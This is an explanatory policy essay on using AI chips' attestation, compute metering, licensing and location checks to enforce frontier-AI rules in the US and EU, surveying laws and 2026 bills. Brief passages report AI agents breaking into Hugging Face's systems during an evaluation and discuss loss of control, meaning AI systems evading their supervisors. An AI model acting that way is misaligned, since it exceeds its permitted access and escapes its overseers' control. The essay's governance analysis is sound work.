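# Using AI chips to enforce rules on domestic frontier AI developers

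## What chip-level enforcement is and why it is considered for domestic developers

Chip-level enforcement means using functions inside AI chips to help a government check or limit what the chips' owners do with them. Such a function, or *chip-level mechanism*, sits in the chip's circuits or in its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. It might report how much work the chip has done, prove something about that work to an outsider, or slow the chip down when its owner lacks permission to run it. Most early proposals concerned chips sold abroad, especially how to keep them out of China. But the same functions could help a regulator enforce rules on *frontier developers* (the companies that train the most capable AI models) in the United States and allied countries.

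### Chips, compute and weights

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in a modern AI model. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, whose H100, introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. Frontier developers connect tens of thousands of these chips with fast links in data centres, which are large buildings that supply power and cooling. Some developers own their data centres, and others rent space or computing time from cloud companies.

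To train a model, chips run huge amounts of data through it and adjust billions of internal numbers, called *model weights*, a little at a time until its predictions are good. The trained weights are in effect a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running it, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called *inference*. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular model gives a great many answers.

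People in the field call all this calculation *compute* and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Some AI rules use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international expert review.

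An H100 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. If it sustains 40% of that, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in about a month, while a university laboratory with 100 chips would need about 79 years.

Regulators consider chips mainly because they are physical objects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas only one party can hold a given chip at a time. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The chips they need are also a tiny share of the industry's output. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip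 for data centres, so a rule about those chips would not affect phones, cars or laptops. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC needs.

### How a chip proves what it is

A regulator who wants to rely on a chip's report needs a reason to trust it, because the chip belongs to the company that the regulator is checking.

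Some of the technology needed for chip-level enforcement is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 lets a customer who rents one in someone else's data centre confirm that the chip is genuine and that the operator is not reading the customer's data. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how this works, and most chip-level mechanisms would rely on the same steps.

Each chip gets its own pair of cryptographic keys at the factory. The chip can sign messages with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot feasibly forge one. Nvidia burns the private key into fuses on the chip and destroys every other copy. It keeps the public key and can issue a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a real Nvidia chip.

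The H100 contains a *root of trust*, a small part that nobody can alter after manufacture and on which every later check depends. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature from Nvidia before running it. Firmware without one does not run, and once the approved firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset. This is called *secure boot*. If an owner writes firmware that under-reports the chip's work, the chip should not start with it.

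In the last step, *attestation*, software acting for an outside party generates a fresh random number and sends it to the chip. The chip returns a report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with a key that traces back to the one in its fuses. A checking service run by Nvidia then follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia, looks for any that Nvidia has revoked, tests the signature and compares the measurements with reference values for that model of chip. The random number prevents an owner from recording a clean report, tampering with the chip and then sending the old report again.

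The article *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, on Google's research site, compares the Nvidia H100's root of trust with similar hardware behind Google's TPUs and in Microsoft's cloud.

This kind of attestation shows a regulator that a chip is genuine and runs certain firmware, but not how many FLOP the chip has performed or for which model. Getting that information requires firmware that counts the operations and signs the total, which is roughly what O'Gara and colleagues propose under the name of compute accounting. The count is only as trustworthy as the firmware that produces it, so the method depends on secure boot. Since an H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, a government would have to act through the chip's designer.

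Nertney lists sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that the H100's design does not cover. That limit is reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers, but physical attacks are a greater concern for a regulator, because a developer that owns its chips can take one to a laboratory and spend months attacking it.

### Monitoring, verifying and enforcing

Chip-level mechanisms do different jobs, though people often discuss them as if they were one thing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts them by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

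Monitoring lets a regulator see how a chip is being used. For example, a meter on the chip could count floating-point operations. The H100 already has performance counters that could do this, but Nvidia included them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because firmware interfaces give access to them.

Verification provides evidence that a developer's claim is true. For instance, a developer might show that it ran a particular safety test on a model and got a particular result, without handing over the weights or the training data. Secrecy matters because the weights may be worth billions of dollars, and the developer will resist any check that requires giving them to an official.

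Enforcement changes what the chip can do. The standard example is *offline licensing*, in which a chip slows or stops unless it receives a fresh signed licence from a regulator. The chip doesn't need a constant network connection, because someone can deliver the licence as a small file. In one version Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out.

These functions fail in different ways, so an argument for one may not carry over to another. If a meter breaks or a developer fools it, the regulator must again rely on the developer's word. A failure in a licensing system stops chips that may be halfway through a lawful training run or serving a model that hospitals and banks depend on. A government could therefore sensibly want metering but reject a system that can shut chips down.

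These mechanisms are also at different stages of readiness. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing compute, including both ordinary administrative tools and functions on the chip. Nearly all the ones a government could use today are ordinary tools: cloud companies' billing records, power readings, inspectors' visits, and a cloud company's ability to close an account. On-chip meters and off-switches still need research and development. The term *governed chip* is best kept for a chip with a working mechanism that a regulator can rely on. The H100 has good foundations but is not yet a governed chip by that standard.

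### Where the idea came from

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls were hard to enforce because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell through a third country. Two reports in 2024 proposed building part of the enforcement into the chips.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current operating licence. The report noted that much of the necessary technology was already widely used, for example to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and to stop cheating in multiplayer games. The technology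 still had to be made resistant to a determined attacker with physical access to the chip, which the report estimated would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. It named export controls as the promising near-term use, and listed helping developers to report large training runs credibly among later applications.

The other was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND. Exports shaped that report even more, since they were looking for technical features that might justify exempting a chip from export controls. One such feature was offline licensing. Another, the "fixed set", would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

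This work always considered domestic uses to some extent. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal licensing scheme that a firmware update could deliver to some existing chips. Its abstract opens with a purpose broader than export control, which is to prevent the unregulated training of dangerous frontier models. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues went further and argued that chip-level mechanisms should focus on frontier developers.

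Legislators have mostly focused on exports. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require safeguards such as location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that covers only chips that go to or move within a foreign country, so a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas would not need these safeguards.

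### Why the question now arises at home

The export case depends on China needing American chips, and China needs them less than it did. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalls that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. For the first half of 2026, the research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei, its largest Chinese rival, at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). American policy is only part of the reason, since Beijing had already turned to promoting domestic designs when the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there again. American rules cannot put an enforcement mechanism into a chip that Huawei designs and sells inside China.

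It is too early to dismiss the export case for governed chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia keeps its lead in the most demanding work even as Chinese suppliers take more than half of their home market. But the shift toward Chinese suppliers is clear enough that advocates of governed chips should consider what else the chips could be used for.

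Chip-level enforcement suits American and allied frontier developers because they train on chips that American companies design and factories in allied countries make. Their governments can therefore set conditions on the hardware whatever happens in China. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly recommends that states locate stockpiles of AI chips within their own jurisdictions as well as abroad.

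Chip-level mechanisms may also be easier to engineer for domestic use. The CNAS report counts anyone who tries to get round a mechanism as an adversary, including a company evading regulation, but the protection it calls for depends on whether inspectors can reach the chip. A smuggled chip in a hidden data centre has to be tamper-proof, because no inspector will see it. Where inspectors can visit from time to time, a tamper-evident chip may be enough, meaning one on which any attempt to open or alter it leaves permanent marks. An American regulator with the right legal powers can inspect chips in domestic data centres.

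Chip-level mechanisms may be worth having to enforce rules on domestic frontier developers, even if China's chips remain ungoverned. They could help verify a *compute report*, in which a developer tells the regulator how much compute it used and for what. They could help enforce a *training licence*, the official permission a developer needs before starting a run above a set size. They could also make stolen model weights harder to run, by tying the weights to particular chips or by denying a thief access to suitable chips.

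Supporters of these uses point to the weakness of existing oversight. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check. O'Gara and colleagues add that a company in a race will find it easier to obey a rule if it can see that its rivals are obeying too. Sceptics answer that a domestic developer, unlike a smuggler, has offices, employees and bank accounts within reach of a court, so audits, fines and the threat of prosecution should achieve most of the needed enforcement without new hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), who advocate the technology, lend the sceptics some support. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they argue that the most distinctive advantages of such chips are in international governance, where states cannot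 count on each other's courts.

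## The rules a regulator would have to enforce

A chip can help enforce a rule only if breaking the rule changes something the chip can record. In principle, a chip can record how much computation it did, when, and alongside which other chips, but not whether a developer reported an accident to the state. The case for using chips to enforce rules on domestic developers therefore depends heavily on what the rules cover.

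In the laws in force as of December 2026, compute mostly determines which developers a law covers, while the duties concern safety plans, tests and incident reports. Two proposals from the last weeks of 2026, one in Congress and one in California, would let officials limit compute directly.

### Compute as a threshold

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report its training plans, its protections for the model weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

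The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a cluster of linked chips in one data centre that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size is easier to check than a training run, because an inspector can see the building, the power supply and the chips. The FLOP in a training run accumulate over weeks and are recorded in the developer's own logs.

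In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced the order with a statute.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and still applies. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Developers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also record the training compute in technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request.

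The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers estimate the figure in two ways. One counts the operations that the model's design requires. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × average utilisation

Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of their peak speed, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 5.2 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 10^26 FLOP. All four inputs are facts about the chips, so this kind of threshold suits chip-level checks. Utilisation, the percentage of peak speed achieved, is the easiest input to understate. If the developer reported 30% instead of 40%, its total would fall to about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold but still far above the European one.

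The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission still starts from the developer's own estimate of a model's training compute.

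### State laws on safety plans and incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any further training the developer does after the initial run. Developers whose revenues also exceed $500 million have heavier duties, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

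Those developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and keep the published version up to date. They must also publish summaries of their assessments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

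Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

When the Governor of California (2025) announced the law, experts who had advised the state praised it as a step toward "trust but verify". The law still relies more on trust than on verification, because it does not require an outside audit. The state mostly sees what developers publish or report and what whistleblowers disclose.

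The weakness of this arrangement became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether even this attack met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

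Governed chips would probably not have helped, because the chips that ran those agents were doing ordinary inference. A compute meter would have shown normal usage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and $500 million revenue test. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

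Both states leave it to developers to recognise that the law covers them. This is seldom in doubt for the largest companies. OpenAI or Google could not plausibly claim to be below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and a regulator can know this without special chips. Once a company has crossed the threshold, using more compute adds no new duties, so it has little reason to lie about the exact amount. Better evidence would matter mainly for a company that is near the threshold or hides a large training run altogether.

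### What the White House has agreed with developers

The Trump administration has relied on agreements with companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

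Stan describes these pledges as voluntary and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), also calls the accord "nonbinding". The accord carries no penalty for a company that misses the deadline for hiring an auditor, though doing so would embarrass the company and annoy the administration.

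It is less clear whether developers also need the government's approval before they release a model. A Senate bill would require this approval, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", which suggests that developers already wait for approval. But Congress has passed no law that gives the government this power. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but that the White House had not released it. Approval is most likely a working practice that developers accept. Outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet, or what would happen if a developer released one without approval.

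There is also some doubt about who would judge the models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. If a regulator's independence is in question, evidence that others can check becomes more valuable, and signed reports from chips could provide it. But those reports would have to be about something the chips can measure, and the White House's commitments are not about anything of that kind.

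### Three bills in Congress

Earlier in 2026, the main proposals in Congress paired federal duties with preemption, meaning federal law would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws.

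By December the bills had become stricter and no longer preempted stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, none of which has become law. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Obernolte introduced the original version in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

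Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer could still finish an enormous training run without permission, whereas some advocates of chip-level enforcement have in mind a licence for training itself. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor (Maloy). The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes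 civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing centre could require a developer to stay within limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". The main inputs are compute, data and the work of researchers, some of which AI systems now do. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, so a limit on inputs could well become a limit on compute. It could set a maximum size for a training run or a maximum rate of growth from one year to the next.

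A limit on growth in compute would give developers a reason to overstate their use. If the rule let a company double its compute each year, a higher figure this year would raise next year's allowance. The regulator would need figures that were neither too high nor too low, and a tamper-proof meter would not be enough by itself, because a company can run pointless calculations to raise its total.

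Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act early in 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

### California's proposal to cap compute

California may be the first to adopt such rules. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill mainly targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

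The bill would both require reporting and set limits. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, frontier developers would publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing resources, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists three categories for dividing those resources: reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers.

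The limits are more novel. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute that developers use for recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of the independent evaluations was still being worked out. According to Data Governance Signal, the state could also require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks, but before setting limits it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

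In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27 and says it could greatly slow progress in AI capabilities, which is its purpose. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also expects some very good objections to its key provisions, and reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, dislikes capping a fraction of compute.

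That worry has some merit. Suppose the cap is 20% and a developer has 500,000 chips, so it may use 100,000 of them for self-improving research. If it then buys another 250,000 chips to serve customers, its allowance rises to 150,000 even though the cap is still 20%. The state could lower the percentage every quarter to compensate, but it would have to keep up with the industry's construction.

A cap on the share of compute used for a given purpose also depends on how the developer labels its work. A developer can run the same model on the same chips for a paying customer or for its own research agents, and the computations look much alike. With 500,000 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40% of peak, relabelling 5% of the work would hide about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP each month, more than twice the EU's threshold.

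Unlike the thresholds in SB 53, SB 27's cap would give a developer a reason to misreport its compute use every month. SB 27 is therefore the proposal that most needs good evidence about compute. Chips could help establish how much compute a developer used in total, but showing how much went to each purpose would also require other records.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a companion bill, AB 1, on the same day. It would strengthen SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large frontier developers, which the bill defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan's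 office says the reporting duty would cover the previous summer's loss-of-control incidents.

AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz. A developer with 10,000 H100s could reach that in about a month but would need most of a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. More companies would therefore be near the threshold, including some that a regulator has never had reason to look at. Independent evidence of compute would be more useful under AB 1 than under SB 53, even though AB 1 is mainly about evaluators and incidents.

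Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form and describes SB 27 as much more aggressive. The legislature will not begin serious work on either bill until January 2027.

### The Chip Security Act would not reach chips at home

The most prominent American bill about functions built into chips would do little for any of these rules. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. The wording may change in negotiations over the annual defence bill, but the bill's purpose has always been to stop smuggling, which has become a more pressing concern for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, members questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

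The dispute over whether the Act is feasible also concerns a problem that hardly arises in domestic regulation. The main safeguard is location verification, in which a trusted server times how long a chip takes to return a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the chip's private key.

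Supporters argue that verifying chips' locations is cheap and that existing chips can do much of it with new software. Nvidia has built an optional location service for its customers, but it strongly opposes mandatory controls in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Slow networks also make the location estimates rough, and someone has to run trusted servers close enough to the chips for the estimates to be useful.

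A domestic regulator usually knows where a frontier developer's chips are, because the data centres are enormous and the companies announce many of them. The regulator also wants to know what the chips are doing, which a timed reply doesn't show.

The Act could still help indirectly. Nvidia sells the same basic designs at home and abroad, so if it hardened its chips against tampering to satisfy an export rule, American buyers would probably get the hardened version too. Under the committee's wording, exports would include chips shipped to allied countries, so the rule would cover an allied developer's chips but not an American competitor's. In both cases, a government would need a separate law to use the mechanism to check how much compute a developer had used.

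### What chips could observe

The table shows what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each rule, what evidence it has or would have, and what governed chips could add.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What the regulator must observe | Main evidence | What chips could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; size of large clusters | Developers' reports | FLOP totals and number of chips |
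| EU AI Act (in force) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP; evaluations, incidents and security | Developers' notifications and documents | FLOP totals |
| SB 53 (in force) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; safety plans and incidents | Published plans, incident reports and whistleblowers | FLOP totals near the threshold |
| RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers' filings | FLOP totals near the threshold |
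| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditors, safety teams and internal standards | Companies' announcements | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Risk management, evaluations and incidents | Independent verifiers | Little |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Evaluations and release | Independent verifiers | Little |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluations; growth in capabilities or inputs | Government evaluators inside companies | FLOP totals, if the regulator limits compute |
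| SB 27 (bill) | Share of compute by purpose; delay before internal use | Monthly reports that independent evaluators verify | Total compute, and some evidence of purpose |
| AB 1 (bill) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP; risk assessments and incidents | Evaluators inside companies; 24-hour reports | FLOP totals near the threshold |
| Chip Security Act (bill) | Location of chips abroad | Location checks | Location, but not for chips in the United States |

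Chips are most useful for enforcing rules about amounts of compute, including the thresholds, any limit on the size of a training run and the old duty to report large clusters. All of these rules require the regulator to have a number, which the developer's chips produce as they work. But metering each chip isn't enough. Someone also has to add up the readings from tens of thousands of chips, decide which chips were used in the same training run, and make sure that none are missing from the count.

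Chips can record much less that is relevant to rules about release. A developer's chips do more inference once a model is on the market, but the release is public anyway. Chips would be more useful for rules about internal use, which is hidden. Under SB 27 or AB 1, a regulator might want to know whether a developer had begun using a new model before it was allowed to. A chip that could attest to which weights it was running would provide useful evidence, though no such system is in regular use for regulation.

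Even if a chip could prove the result of an evaluation, it could not show that the evaluation was a good one or that the developer took the result seriously. Chips would help even less with incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services needs to hear within a day that a model has broken into someone else's network, and it is far more likely to learn this from an employee, an evaluator or the victim than from a count of floating-point operations.

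## Which risks can be reduced when only Western chips are governed

If only American and allied developers had to use governed chips, Chinese developers could still train any model they liked. How much this matters depends on the risk. Some harms can come only from the most capable models, so Western rules reduce them only while Western companies build those models. Other harms depend on who controls a company or where someone rents chips, and China's progress hardly affects those harms.

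### Risks inside Western companies

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't stop it. Only a system capable enough to evade its human supervisors poses this risk, so it appears first at the leading developers. Domestic rules can reduce the risk while those developers are Western, but only temporarily. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, they will build an equally capable system seven months later, with whatever precautions they choose. Western developers could use those months to learn how such systems fail and publish their findings, though nobody could make a Chinese company act on them.

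A second danger is that Western developers compete by cutting corners. O'Gara and colleagues compare this to a security dilemma, in which each company breaks the rules for fear that the others already have. Proof of compliance helps most if a company's closest rivals are under the same rules, as they were in December 2026. In the latest scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points, the best models from OpenAI and Google have 62 each, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, "Why are American models ahead again?").

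With governed chips, each of these American companies could verify that the others were staying within a compute limit without learning what they were training. The chips could not be used to detect whether a rival had done too little safety testing, which is the more common shortcut.

Developers can also use unreleased models to automate their own research, and outsiders may not find out for months. The strongest models are the most useful for this, so the risk is again greatest at the leading companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data. According to 祁, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests the effect is already large.

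Reliable compute totals would help a regulator notice computing that a developer has not accounted for. Suppose a developer has 500,000 chips, and its customers' bills and declared training runs account for the work of 425,000. The regulator could ask what the other 75,000 were doing, which it might not know to ask without the total. It would need information from beyond the chips to find the answer.

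A few executives or engineers at an AI company could also try to seize power by training a model to be secretly loyal to them, or by running thousands of agents for their own purposes. This risk depends much less on China, because insiders at an American company would use American models on American chips. Western rules could help even if a Chinese company took the lead. If chips attested which weights they were running, a secret version of a model would leave a record. That record would have to go directly to someone outside the company, since the plotters might control what the company reports. A government with the power to switch chips off could also misuse that power.

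### Misuse of rented chips

When people rent chips to misuse AI, the location of the chips matters more than where the model comes from. If a criminal runs a Chinese model on rented American chips, Western governments can still regulate the company that rents them out. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends checking who uses frontier systems through the cloud. These checks rely on customers' identities and payments, so they don't need special chips.

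A compute meter would add little protection against misuse, which can take very little compute. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s at one byte each. A group that rented 40 H100s and ran them at 40% of their peak speed for a month would perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for training. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent that much compute. A customer whom Western cloud companies turn away can also look for chips elsewhere.

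### What stays out of reach

Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. American developers have released open-weight models too, but USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open development and rapid deployment as China's national approach. Once the weights are public, people can run them on any suitable chips, including old ones and Chinese ones. They can also remove the model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. A Western government can forbid its own companies to publish dangerous weights, but it can't recall weights already published in Beijing.

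Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If a closed Western model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability by the summer. Rules on the Western developer would give defenders those months to fix vulnerable software, but would not keep the ability from criminals for long.

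Western rules might cover some of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but a company that disliked the conditions would have one more reason to switch to Huawei's chips in China, which the rules can't apply to.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models varied widely during 2026. Epoch AI put the average gap from 2023 to 2025 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI also thought the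 gap was widening.

Kimi K3 changed many people's minds in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, three fewer than the leader, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models in one coding test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot AI, published.

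However, the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He also suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

By autumn the estimates were even further apart. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence report that the performance gap had shrunk from 15% earlier in the year to about 3%. Two months later, 祁 found no Chinese model in Artificial Analysis's top ten. Much of that change came from a revision to the test. In late October Artificial Analysis had added more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions, and the Kimi model that had ranked fourth fell to twelfth.

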